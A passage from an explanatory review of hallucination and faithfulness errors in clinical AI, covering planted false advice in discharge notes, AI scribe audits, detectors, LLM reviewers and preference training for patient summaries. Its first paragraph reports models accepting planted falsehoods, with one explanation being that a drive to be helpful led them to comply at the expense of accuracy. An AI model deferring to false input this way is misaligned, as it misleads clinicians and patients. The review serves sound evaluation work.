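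GPT-5, a newer model, did worse without the warning and better with it. In *New Model, Old Risks?*, Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) report that it adopted or elaborated on the planted detail in 65% of runs, and that adding a warning reduced this to 7.67%. This suggests that the model could often recognize the invented detail but didn't challenge it by default. One possible reason, given in *When helpfulness backfires*, is that too much emphasis on being helpful can lead models to comply with a request at the expense of accuracy.

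When a model repeats an invented diagnosis, its output matches the text it was given, but if it goes on to explain how the disease develops, it adds claims that the text doesn't support. The measured rates combine the two, so they don't measure faithful copying alone.

The follow-up study, published in February 2026, is closer to hospital practice. Two physicians took a set of real discharge notes and inserted one false recommendation into each. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives an example that several models accepted, advice to drink cold milk for bleeding caused by an inflamed esophagus. The researchers also used health myths from social media and simulated cases, and ran more than 3.4 million prompts through 20 models.

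Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that models accepted the false advice in 46.1% of tests with discharge notes, compared with 8.9% for myths from Reddit. The two collections contained different falsehoods, so this gap does not by itself show that clinical wording makes models more likely to accept a false claim. Myths that circulate online may also have well-known rebuttals online, which a model could have learned in training.

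Prompts that presented the same claims in different ways provide better evidence that wording matters. Models were more likely to accept a claim when the prompt added that a senior clinician had confirmed it, but acceptance fell by almost 20 percentage points when the prompt added that many people believed it, perhaps because that phrase is a familiar sign of a bad argument.

The 46.1% might understate how often models pass on planted advice when writing summaries. The prompts in *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* asked models to identify incorrect or fabricated information, an instruction that a model writing a summary usually does not have. Consistent with this, GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the falsehoods in this study, compared with 53% in the earlier one, where it was interpreting cases. The cases also differed, so the task may not account for the whole gap.

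Warnings are easy to add to a prompt, and more recent evidence also supports using them. *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes a Mount Sinai-led experiment in which brief reminders lowered the rate of potentially harmful choices from 16.6% to 10.1% across 20 models. The experiment did not measure how often models repeated planted facts, so it supports warnings only indirectly. A warning could also do harm by making a model doubt correct entries. A full test would include unaltered records and count how often the model rejected true details.

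### Truth and agreement with the record

Truth and agreement with the record can combine in four ways.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the record | "Takes apixaban", for the invented patient at discharge | "Drink cold milk for the bleeding", copied from the altered discharge note |
| Contradicts the record | "Creatinine was 1.1 on 1 March", when someone had mistyped the result as 11 | "Takes 525 mg of venlafaxine a day", when one prescription had replaced the other |

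The table does not cover claims that the record neither supports nor contradicts. One example is the statement that Monomil XL contains clopidogrel, because a patient's record normally names a product without listing its ingredients.

Errors about medicine and errors about the patient need to be checked against different sources. Normand and colleagues suggest automatic lookups in the British National Formulary, a standard drug reference, and in the NHS dictionary of medicines. Either source should correct the claim about Monomil XL, but it couldn't show how much venlafaxine the pregnant woman was taking. A drug reference might even make that false alarm seem more credible by confirming that 525 mg is a high dose.

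A checker that compares output only with the chart has the opposite weakness. It should catch the venlafaxine error but would pass the advice about cold milk, because the note contains it. Catching that advice requires clinical guidance from outside the record. A system that summarizes charts and also gives medical advice therefore needs both checks, and its developers should report the two error rates separately.

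### When the record itself is wrong

Suppose the chart gives the invented patient's first creatinine result as 11 mg/dL, a typing error for 1.1. If the model copies 11, its summary is faithful to the chart but misleading. If it writes 1.1 without comment, the summary is true, but the doctor reading it can't tell that the model changed the value, and the error stays in the chart for the next reader. A model that silently corrects values will also sometimes replace an unusual value that was right.

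A safer summary would report the entry and the reason to doubt it. For example, "The chart lists 11 on 1 March, but this does not fit the patient's other results" is both true and consistent with the record. Similarly, the summary could accurately describe the planted advice as "The discharge note recommends cold milk, which is not standard treatment" instead of passing the error on to the patient as "drink cold milk".

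A clinician can check treatment advice against a guideline, but checking a doubtful fact about the patient requires evidence from the laboratory, the pharmacy, another part of the chart or the patient. The woman with type 1 diabetes, for example, could have explained her insulin supply in a sentence. Someone with the authority to amend the record should correct any error there, because a correction that appears only in a summary leaves the source of the error in place.

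A test of faithfulness should count a claim as correct if it accurately repeats a false entry in the patient's record, and a separate score should show that the claim is untrue. If the faithfulness test counted such claims as errors, a model could improve its score by ignoring entries that looked unlikely.

### Whether a stronger model helps

Larger models were better at spotting false medical advice. In the 2026 study of planted falsehoods, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the falsehoods on average, while those with more than 30 billion typically accepted less than 25%. Medical training did not guarantee better results, and some of the specialized models did much worse than GPT-4o. One specialized model, MediPhi, accepted no falsehoods, but only because it refused to answer almost everything.

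The NHS study found a similar pattern. Its scores, from 0 to 1, combined finding the right problems with proposing the right actions. gpt-oss-120b scored 0.459 and the smaller gpt-oss-20b scored 0.334. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma model, scored 0.239, slightly ahead of the general version's 0.196. The comparison may favor gpt-oss-120b, because the answer key came from the clinician's marks on that model's output. Allowing gpt-oss-120b more reasoning lowered its score to 0.435, mainly because it raised more false alarms.

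These scores mix every kind of failure, so they can't show whether size reduces contradictions. It may help less with them than with errors about medicine. A larger model is more likely to have learned what Monomil XL contains, but it can't work out from medical knowledge whether a particular woman takes one prescription or two. Stronger recall can even lead a model to use what it learned in training instead of the supplied text, as the tests with altered documents in the previous section suggested. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Current ones probably make fewer errors about medicine, but their errors about the patient need to be measured separately.

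### Repeated samples and attention

A common way to look for errors without any reference is to ask the model the same question several times. Semantic entropy, one version of this method, groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread:

H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the total probability of answers with meaning c. If the model makes up a new answer each time, the probability is spread over many meanings and H is large. With ten equally likely meanings, H is about 2.3 nats.

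In the NHS reviews, the model gave three incompatible descriptions of Monomil XL, each for a different patient. This suggests the kind of instability that semantic entropy would detect, although the descriptions came from different records rather than repeated samples from the same record.

A contradiction of the record can be much more stable across samples. Suppose copied medication lists lead a model to give "warfarin" a probability of 95% and "apixaban" 5%. Ten samples would all name warfarin about 60% of the time, and H would be only 0.2 nats. The ten answers come from the same model reading the same chart, so they share one misreading and are not independent opinions. Learned facts can have the same effect. *The Map of Misbelief* gives the hypothetical example of a text that dates the founding of Google to 2001 and a model that answers 1998. The model would probably give that answer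 every time, because 1998 is correct and well known.

Agreement between runs can mislead even when the overall decision is right. In repeated runs of the NHS system, a patient the model had flagged once was flagged again 96.4% of the time. Yet among the 206 patients with real problems, the model correctly identified all of the patient's problems in only 121.

*The Map of Misbelief* compares sampling with a method based on attention. For each token the model writes, the method, called RAUQ, calculates a confidence value:

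cₜ = α pₜ + (1 − α) aₜ cₜ₋₁

Here pₜ is the model's probability for the token, aₜ is an attention weight, and α sets the balance between pₜ and the confidence carried over from the previous token. Low values of c across an answer suggest an error. The original method uses attention to the previous token. The paper's variant averages attention over the whole input, on the theory that a model that attends little to its source is relying on memory.

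The researchers tested six open models, taking ten samples per question for the sampling methods. Semantic entropy performed best on questions about Wikipedia facts and about things that do not exist, where a model without knowledge tends to make up an answer. It performed poorly when the difficulty lay in the supplied text.

The paper reports AUROC for Qwen-2.5-7B on passages that contradict themselves. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5. Semantic entropy scored 0.469, slightly worse than guessing. The original attention method scored 0.709 and the input-averaging variant 0.722, so most of the advantage over semantic entropy came from the original method. With all the test sets combined, the gap for Qwen was much smaller, with semantic entropy at 0.772 and the best attention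 variant at 0.795.

Even 0.722 may be optimistic for clinical use, because the researchers chose α to maximize AUROC on the same benchmarks they used for testing. Also, when a passage contradicts itself, the right response is that the question has no answer. Such a passage is more like a chart with two conflicting entries than a clear chart that the model misreads.

This detector also seems badly suited to finding one kind of contradiction. A model that copies "warfarin" from an old admission list may attend strongly to its input as it does so, and an average over the whole chart would not reveal that its attention is on the wrong entry.

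## Three AI scribes checked against 142 consultations

An AI scribe records the conversation between a clinician and a patient and drafts a clinical note from it. The source record is therefore the conversation, usually as a transcript. It is far shorter than a hospital chart and contains no years of copied notes, so a reviewer can compare all of it with the output. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for three commercial scribes, which they call A, B and C. They ran the same 142 consultations through each product, mostly in August 2026, and checked the resulting 565 notes.

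No real patients took part. In 57 of the consultations, UK clinicians talked to actors. Another 45 were simulated visits to US clinics. The researchers wrote the remaining 40 and, in 30 of them, planted details that scribes tend to mishandle. Scribes B and C received replayed audio. Scribe A received a transcript and wrote two notes per consultation in different formats, so it produced half of all the notes.

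### From 13,678 candidates to 618 findings

Claude Opus 5, a model from Anthropic, searched every note twelve times. In each of eleven searches it looked for one kind of error, such as a wrong dose or a missing fact, and in the twelfth it looked for anything else. The same model rated the importance of the 13,678 candidate errors it found, and the researchers dropped the 7,780 with low ratings.

Two models, Claude Opus 5 again and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then reviewed the other 5,898 candidates using the full note and transcript. Their instructions were to refute a candidate if that was at all defensible or if they were uncertain. Both models upheld 423 candidates and rejected 4,663. A third model, GPT-5.4, decided the 812 on which they disagreed and upheld 195, bringing the total upheld to 618.

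These 618 findings came from 177 notes, so 31.3% of notes had at least one (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%). The number of separate errors is smaller than 618 because several searches could find the same one, but these repeats don't affect the share of notes. A model grouped findings that a single correction would fix, which gave about 265 errors. A simpler comparison of the findings' wording gave 352 to 529.

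The overall rate depends on the mix of consultations. It was 43% for the UK consultations, 28% for the US ones and 17% for those the researchers wrote. Rates also differed by product, at 21% for Scribe A, 40% for B and 42% for C, but the comparison isn't fair because Scribe A did not have to recognise speech.

### Contradictions of the conversation

The findings include several kinds of contradiction, grouped below. Most groups come from only a few consultations, and their sizes include repeats, so they show that an error occurs but not how often.

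| Kind | In the consultation | In the note | Findings in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | Up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets, four times a day | 500 mg up to four times a day | Part of a mixed group of 111, from 33 consultations |
| Laboratory value | HbA1c of about 7.7%, as the patient remembered it | 7.0% | 21, from 4 consultations |
| Plan recorded as done | An ECG still to be arranged | ECG performed | 32, from 11 consultations |
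| Option recorded as an order | A choice between two antibiotics | Two prescriptions | 14, from 4 consultations |
| Symptom recorded as denied | Inflamed knees, with swelling and redness on examination | No swelling or redness | 16, from 4 consultations |
| Wrong relative | Breast cancer in the patient's maternal grandmother | Breast cancer in the patient's mother | 18, from 1 consultation |
| Retracted treatment | A thumb splint proposed, then withdrawn | Thumb splint applied | 11, from 1 consultation |

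The paracetamol note halves the maximum dose, but a simple search for its numbers would miss the error because both "500 mg" and "four times a day" occur in the transcript. The same is true of "creatinine peaked at 1.1" in the invented chart. The HbA1c error is easier to find by comparing numbers. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the past few months, and 7.0% is a common treatment target, so the altered value could make a patient's diabetes look better controlled than it is.

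Recording a planned test as done is an error of status, like listing a stopped drug as current. The next clinician might not order an ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity, because the note shows the patient has already had one. The groups for plans and options contain 46 findings. A model using a written clinical scale graded 44 of them as critical, meaning they could plausibly change treatment or affect safety.

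The splint error depends on which of two statements came last. The clinician proposed a thumb spica, which holds the thumb still, and then said, "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". One note reads "Thumb spica applied". Fox and colleagues could not fit this error into any category of the existing schemes, because the scribe neither invented the splint nor simply reversed a statement. The note still contradicts the consultation, since the clinician's second remark cancelled the first, just as the 3 March order cancelled warfarin. The 11 findings amount to about two distinct errors, one from each of two products.

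Scribes B and C also described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't. Scribe C's note has an examination section that describes the patient's rash. Fox and colleagues class such findings as additions, because the examination does not occur in the conversation. They are also contradictions, because the conversation rules out an examination.

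Some errors may have begun before a language model wrote anything. Scribe C replaced Cetraben, a skin moisturizer, with cetirizine, an antihistamine with a similar-sounding name. It also replaced ibuprofen with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug nobody had mentioned. We can't tell from the finished notes whether the software transcribed the drug names incorrectly or transcribed them correctly and then wrote something else. If the errors were already in the transcript, a language model that read it more accurately would not have prevented them.

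### Omissions and inventions

Contradictions were probably a minority of the findings. Fox and colleagues sorted the 618 findings into wrong output (207), additions (181), omissions (143) and irrelevant or misplaced text (46), and left 41 unclassified. "Wrong output" is the closest class to contradiction, but it leaves out the telephone examinations and includes some claims that the conversation neither supports nor contradicts. For example, when a patient said that the pain had started yesterday, the scribe counted back from the day the researchers ran the recording and wrote 9 August 2026 in the note.

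In one omission, a patient answered a question about allergies, but the note recorded a new prescription and no allergy status. In another, a clinician told a patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but Scribe A's note left out the diagnosis. All 53 findings in that group came from Scribe A, in both of its formats, which suggests a fault in how that product structures its notes.

Invented details often filled gaps in the audio. One note had "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug, in place of a patient's inaudible name. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an allergy to aspirin. The recording doesn't support this claim or contradict it, but a false allergy could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin, which is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack.

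### The reviewer's instruction

Fox and colleagues then tested how much their review method had affected the count. They drew 115 notes, with 1,295 candidate errors, and had Claude Opus 5 review the candidates again under a more lenient instruction. The model, its settings, the notes and the transcripts stayed the same.

The strict instruction excludes paraphrases, normal note-writing conventions, justified clinical inferences and anything clinically immaterial. The lenient one covers any problem, even a minor or arguable one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

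| Reviewer | Instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both, with GPT-5.4 deciding splits | Strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing the instruction raised the share of upheld candidates by almost 70 percentage points. It reversed 902 verdicts, all from rejected to upheld. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction had a much smaller effect on candidates but still doubled the share of notes with an error. Adding the second reviewer and the tiebreak made almost no difference.

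The strict instruction requires a conflict between note and transcript to be both real and important, so a reviewer can reject a discrepancy that is real but trivial. The lenient instruction relaxes both requirements. The results therefore don't show that models can't agree on whether a note conflicts with a transcript. Asking separately whether a conflict exists and whether it matters would show how much of the 70 points comes from importance alone.

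The strict review also upheld candidate errors more often when a reader could settle them by looking at the text. It upheld 32.2% of candidates about wrong doses or measured values and 14.4% of those about reversed statements, such as a reported symptom recorded as denied, but only 6.1% of those about omissions and 4.5% of those about plans or possibilities recorded as definite. Deciding whether a fact belongs in a note, or how firmly a clinician had committed to a plan, takes more judgment. The census therefore probably undercounts planned tests recorded as done more than it undercounts wrong doses.

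This selectivity helps explain why published audits report such different shares of omissions. In earlier studies, mostly with human reviewers, omissions made up 54% to 86% of errors, compared with 23% in the census. The search for omissions produced 1,284 candidates, of which the panel upheld 78. If the panel had upheld them at the same 24.6% rate as candidates for fabricated content, it would have upheld about 316.

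A vendor's study cited by Fox and colleagues also found that the error rate depended on the standard (Vachhani and colleagues, 2026). When reasonable clinical inferences counted as supported, the share of content flagged as hallucinated in the same notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1%. An error rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the exact rule reviewers applied, and two products' rates are comparable only if the rule was the same.

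### The clinicians' checks

One of the researchers, a physician, reviewed 30 candidates without knowing which the panel had upheld. The physician judged 20 of the 21 upheld findings to be genuine errors, a precision of 95% (confidence interval 77% to 99%). A clinician not otherwise involved in the study then reviewed a new sample and accepted all 12 upheld findings in it.

Both samples also included candidates that the panel had rated as important but rejected, and the two clinicians accepted all 13 of these. The panel may have been stricter than practicing clinicians would be, in which case 31.3% is too low by clinicians' standards. Alternatively, the two clinicians may have agreed because people tend to agree when asked to confirm an error. They accepted 45 of 46 items in total, and the samples contained no decoys to test whether they would reject a baseless one.

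There is a little evidence against simple agreement. In a separate exercise, the physician reviewed ten omissions that the panel had rejected, judged eight of the rejections fair and abstained on two. But most of those items included only part of the note, and the exercise provides no evidence about the second clinician.

These checks covered 33 of the 618 findings and measured only precision. No clinician independently searched the notes for errors that all twelve searches had missed, and nobody examined the 7,780 candidates that the first filter removed, so the study has no estimate of recall. It also did not measure how many of the errors a doctor would have caught before signing the note. The researchers have a commercial interest in the subject because their company, Composo, builds evaluation tools. They published their prompts, verdicts and supporting quotations from the transcripts,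 but not the notes.

### Conflicts with the patient's chart

None of the three products received a patient record. A scribe connected to one could take the patient's name and sex from it instead of guessing. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with an error from 31.3% to 24.8%. The rate for connected products could differ from 24.8%, because a record might also prevent other errors and would introduce a kind of conflict that the census could not test.

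Suppose the invented patient visits a family doctor a week after leaving hospital and says, "I take my warfarin every evening." A note listing warfarin as current would agree with the conversation but contradict the hospital's orders. Replacing warfarin with the chart's apixaban would contradict the conversation, and could hide a dangerous combination if the patient is taking both drugs.

A useful note would distinguish the patient's account from the hospital record: "Patient reports taking warfarin, which the hospital stopped on 3 March." To write this, the scribe must detect the conflict and follow a rule for reporting it. Comparing the note only with the transcript would not test whether the scribe can do either.

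### Errors per sentence and errors per note

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower error rate, with a hallucination rate of 1.47% and an omission rate of 3.45%. Fifty doctors labeled 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written in 18 experimental configurations. Most of the researchers worked only for Tortus AI, a scribe vendor.

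These percentages have different denominators, so their sum, 4.92%, is not a total error rate. The first is a share of the sentences in the notes, about 191 of 12,999. The second is a share of the sentences in the transcripts, because an omitted fact has no sentence in the note to count.

A small rate per sentence can still affect many notes. If each sentence has a 1.47% chance of containing a hallucination, independently of the others, the chance that a note of n sentences contains at least one is:

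1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ

This gives 14% for a note of 10 sentences, 31% for 25 sentences and 52% for 50. The 25-sentence figure is not directly comparable with the similar 31.3% in the census, which counted omissions as well as false statements and used a different standard.

The independence assumption also makes the result too high if errors cluster in difficult consultations. The census shows some clustering. It has an estimated 265 distinct errors, an average of 0.47 per note. If these were spread at random, about 37% of notes would have at least one error, but only 31.3% did.

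According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, 44% of the hallucinations Asgari and colleagues found were significant enough to affect diagnosis or management. That is about 0.65% of sentences or, under the same assumption, roughly 15% of 25-sentence notes. A vendor could therefore describe a set of notes as 98.5% accurate by sentence, while a hospital could describe the same set as having a significant error in one note in seven.

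### Twenty products in Ontario

A government test in Canada counted errors by product, a third denominator. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, chose scribes that health care providers could buy. The agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes.

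Of the 20 products the agency approved, 12 had recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Nine included invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found". Seventeen missed key details about mental health in at least one of the two tests, and six did so in both.

The 12 products make up 60% of those approved, so the problem was widespread among vendors. But the test doesn't measure how often notes name the wrong drug in practice, because every product was tested on the same two recordings only. One drug name that was hard to make out could account for many of the failures.

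The test conditions may also have made the products look better than they are. Vendors generated the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The Auditor General of Ontario points out that vendors could have run the recordings several times or altered the results. Accuracy counted for 20 of the 530 scoring points, about 4%, compared with 30% for having a presence in Ontario. Accuracy had no minimum mark, so a vendor could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

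Will Falk, a consultant in Toronto, objects that the test took place several years ago and that better systems have since appeared (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). The test does predate April 2025, when the purchasing arrangement took effect, and current products may well do better. However, the notes that Fox and colleagues collected in 2026 still contain swapped drugs, so newer systems have not eliminated the error.

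### Errors that patients noticed

Reports from patients show that such errors also reach real records. In July 2026, Healthwatch, England's statutory patient watchdog, published *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?*, which combines a survey of 4,039 adults with 44 stories that people chose to send in. Several patients had found errors that a health professional had missed. One, who worked in health care, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had it corrected, but was told it was a typo.

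*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives further cases from the watchdog's warning, as the Guardian reported it in August. They fall into the same classes as the census findings. One scribe dropped the word "null" from "null demyelination", so the patient appeared to have nerve damage that the test had ruled out. Another replaced a prescribed drug with a similarly named one. Both are contradictions. A third recorded advice to continue Prozac, an antidepressant that the doctor had not discussed, which is an unsupported claim. A fourth left out an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine, which is an omission.

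Forty-four volunteered stories can't provide an error rate, since people with a bad experience have more reason to write in and patients who never read their notes can't report a mistake. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether scribes make more errors than clinicians. The census can't show this either, because it included no notes written by people. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison, Palm and colleagues (2025), in which reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the scribe's notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. The reviewers may have applied an unusually strict standard, given how many hallucinations they found in physicians' notes.

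## Patient summaries and the effect of training

When clinicians write documents about patients, they often include facts that are not in the text a model will receive. A model trained on these documents to write similar ones may learn to add facts that are not in its source. Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested this on discharge instructions, which tell patients in plain language what happened in hospital and what to do next.

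The notes came from MIMIC-IV-Note, a collection of 331,793 de-identified notes from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The source record for each summary was one section of the patient's note, the "brief hospital course" that doctors write for other clinicians. This section averaged 552 words, and the instructions for patients averaged 113.

### Eleven kinds of error

Two sixth-year medical students marked errors with eleven labels. Nine cover unsupported claims, sorted by content (such as a condition, medication or time). The other two, "contradicted fact" and "incorrect fact", correspond to contradictions and knowledge errors respectively.

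The students marked each error separately, using the shortest stretch of text that had to be replaced to correct it. They accepted general advice such as "Please take your medications as prescribed", even if the hospital course did not mention it.

The students spent 12 to 18 minutes on each summary and often disagreed before they discussed their answers. In the summaries written by models, they had both found the same error in only 59% of cases, and they had given it the same label in 56% of those. They therefore agreed on both the error and its type about a third of the time.

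### What the doctors knew

In 100 summaries written by doctors, the students found 286 departures from the hospital course. Of these, 271 were unsupported claims, 15 were contradictions and none were knowledge errors.

Hegselmann and colleagues do not regard most of these as mistakes. A doctor may have known something that nobody wrote down, or taken a fact from another part of the chart. Plans can also change just before discharge, which could explain some of the 15 contradictions. Comparing the summaries with only one section of the record makes doctors look less faithful than they were.

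Training on these extra facts can teach a model to add details that its source doesn't contain. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that the doctor's text becomes more probable, one token at a time, given the source. Suppose the invented patient's instructions say "take apixaban 5 mg twice a day", but the hospital course mentions only that the doctors started apixaban. Because the dose isn't in the input, the model can make the doctor's sentence more probable only by learning that a dose usually follows the drug's name and which doses are common. It may then add a typical dose for the next patient, whose doctor chose a different one.

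Llama 2, one of the models in the study, was trained on the doctors' original summaries. It similarly generated an instruction for a fictional patient to increase metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1000 mg twice a day. The notes did not support that dose.

To measure the effect, the researchers removed or replaced the marked claims in the doctors' 100 summaries. They fine-tuned one copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the originals and another on the cleaned versions, then had each summarize the same 20 hospital courses. Errors fell from 52 with the originals to 31 with the cleaned versions. The average number of key facts left out barely changed, from 3.8 to 3.7, so the drop in errors was not simply the result of omitting more information.

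Unsupported claims fell from 49 to 27, while contradictions rose from 3 to 4. This is roughly what we would expect from the training data, because about 95% of the claims the researchers had cleaned up were unsupported rather than contradicted.

GPT-4 made far fewer errors. It made 14 with five original examples in its prompt, 8 with five cleaned examples and 9 with no examples. The students noticed no contradictions in any of its 60 summaries.

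### Revision guided by a detector

Cleaning summaries by hand is slow, and *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* automates the work in two ways. The first method revises each summary after the model has written it:

1. The model drafts a summary from the hospital course.
2. A detector marks the parts of the draft that may be wrong.
3. The model receives the hospital course and the marked draft. Its instructions are to remove or correct a marked passage that the source contradicts or does not support, to keep one that is accurate, and to add important facts that the draft left out.
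4. The detector checks the new version, and the cycle repeats until it finds nothing more or reaches a fixed limit.

The researchers tried two detectors. MedCat is a program that links medical terms to standard concepts, and here it flags concepts in the summary that it can't find in the source. The other, which they call MedAlign, is a language model prompted to find unsupported, contradictory and incorrect statements.

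The second method trains the model so that it needs no detector when writing. Each revision yields a pair of texts, the first draft and the corrected summary. The researchers treated the corrected version as the preferred one, without human labeling, and applied direct preference optimization, which Long and colleagues also used to teach models to copy.

Clinicians who did not know which system had produced each summary then marked the errors with the same eleven labels. Two of them independently labeled each Llama-3.1-8B summary, and the team settled their disagreements. The test set derives from the 20 hospital courses in the 2024 study.

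| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported | Contradicted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| Revised without a detector | 29 | 2 | 31 |
| Revised with MedCat | 24 | 1 | 25 |
| Revised with MedAlign | 17 | 5 | 22 |
| Preference training, with pairs from MedCat | 7 | 8 | 15 |

Fine-tuning on the clinicians' summaries nearly doubled the number of errors, and all the additional ones were unsupported claims. Unsupported procedures rose from 2 to 11 and unsupported medications from 1 to 8. The clinicians' average rating out of 5 rose from 4.05 to 4.53 for fluency but fell from 4.08 to 3.03 for consistency with the source. A reader without the chart might therefore have preferred the less reliable summaries.

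In the paper's main result, preference training cut errors by 48%, from 29 to 15. Unsupported claims fell by two thirds, but the number of contradictions did not change, so their share of the errors rose from about a quarter to more than half.

### Why the contradictions remained

One explanation is that MedCat is used to search for concepts missing from the source. This search would not flag a summary that lists warfarin as current, because warfarin also appears in the invented chart. Pairs of drafts and revisions based on such flags would mostly teach the model to leave out things that are not in the source, a general habit it can apply to any patient. To avoid a contradiction, the model must read a particular record correctly, and the earlier experiments on attention and memory suggest several ways this can fail even when the right value is in the input.

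This explanation doesn't easily account for the result of revision with MedCat, which left only one contradiction. The detector probably contributed little, since revision without any detector left only two. Both procedures include a second look at the hospital course, with an instruction to treat it as authoritative and to check details such as changed or discontinued drugs. The preference-trained model writes its summary in one pass, without this step. It may have learned what corrected summaries tend to look like without learning to compare a summary with the hospital course.

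Without a detector, the second look also increased unsupported claims from 21 to 29, including unsupported medications, which rose from 1 to 6. The instruction to add missing drugs, vital signs and test results may have led the model to include some that were not in the source.

MedAlign's prompt mentions contradictions, yet oddly it left more of them than MedCat did. MedCat produces many false alarms: when Hegselmann and colleagues tested it as a detector on model-written summaries, only 3.4% of its flags were right, and it found 20% of the errors. GPT-4 did somewhat better, with a precision of 13% and a recall of 21.5%. Perhaps MedCat's false alarms led the model to recheck more of its draft, whereas more selective marks led it to overlook the rest. The difference between 1 and 5 could also be due to chance.

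The paper does not report results from running the revision step on the preference-trained model's summaries, or from training on pairs that differ only in a contradiction. Both would be useful next experiments. Researchers could create the pairs by injecting errors, as the developers of the detection system CuraView do to train a detector.

### How much such small counts can show

The fall in unsupported claims from 21 to 7 is fairly convincing. If errors occurred independently and at the same rate in both conditions, a difference at least that large would arise about 1% of the time. The same calculation gives about 4% for the fall in contradictions from 8 to 1, and 11% for the fall from 8 to 2. These calculations probably overstate the evidence, because one misreading can produce several errors in the same summary, and many pairs of conditions in the table could be compared.

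The study found 8 contradictions both before and after preference training, which is too few to show whether the training affected them. On the same assumption, the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of two thirds to a tripling. The study therefore provides no evidence that training reduces contradictions, and its headline figure should not be read as such evidence. The similar result from 2024, with 3 contradictions before training and 4 after, also provides no evidence of a benefit and is based on even fewer contradictions.

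Disagreements over labels also add uncertainty. Moving three or four borderline errors from "contradicted" to "unsupported" would change the results considerably, and the students' record in 2024 shows how easily that could happen.

The same paper reports that total errors fell after preference training in two smaller models, from 26 to 13 for Llama-3.2-3B and from 15 to 13 for Gemma-3-4B. A single clinician counted the errors, and the paper does not report how many were contradictions.

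GPT-5, given only a prompt, made 36 errors, more than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. It may be no less faithful per claim, however. The clinicians rated its summaries higher for relevance (4.08 against 3.23), so it may have included more facts and had more chances to be wrong. Its total can't be compared with GPT-4's 9 errors in 2024, because different people marked the errors.

### Rates on general benchmarks

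Much larger tests of faithfulness to a document exist outside medicine, but the two best-known leaderboards do not separate contradictions from unsupported claims. One belongs to Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In the current version, models summarize more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects that include medicine, law and finance. Vectara's own detector scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The published hallucination rate is the share of summaries that fail, excluding articles the model declined to summarize.

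When Vectara launched this version in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro, a much more capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more technical articles.

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's equivalent, FACTS Grounding. Models summarize or rewrite documents of up to 32,000 tokens, or answer questions about them. Two judge models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, each give a yes-or-no verdict on the whole response. A response fails if it makes even one claim that the document contradicts or doesn't mention. It also fails if it is too vague to answer the request, so the score also reflects unhelpfulness.

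In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude Opus 4.5 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. Newer models have since overtaken this generation, so neither set of results shows how well the best current models perform.

The judges' own errors also affect these scores. Cheng and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human ratings of 320 responses, about 79% of which people considered grounded. GPT-5 matched the human verdict 72% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash 76%. A judge that labelled every response grounded would have matched more often, but it would have missed every ungrounded response. The researchers therefore chose judges by a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

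The published figures imply that GPT-5 correctly rejected 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses but wrongly rejected 69 grounded ones, for a recall of 68% and a precision of 40%. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly rejected 33 and wrongly rejected 42. The two judges' average grounding score for this set would have been about 70%, although 79% of the responses were grounded. Leaderboard scores near 70% may therefore understate how often responses are grounded, though the judges' error rates could differ for other models.

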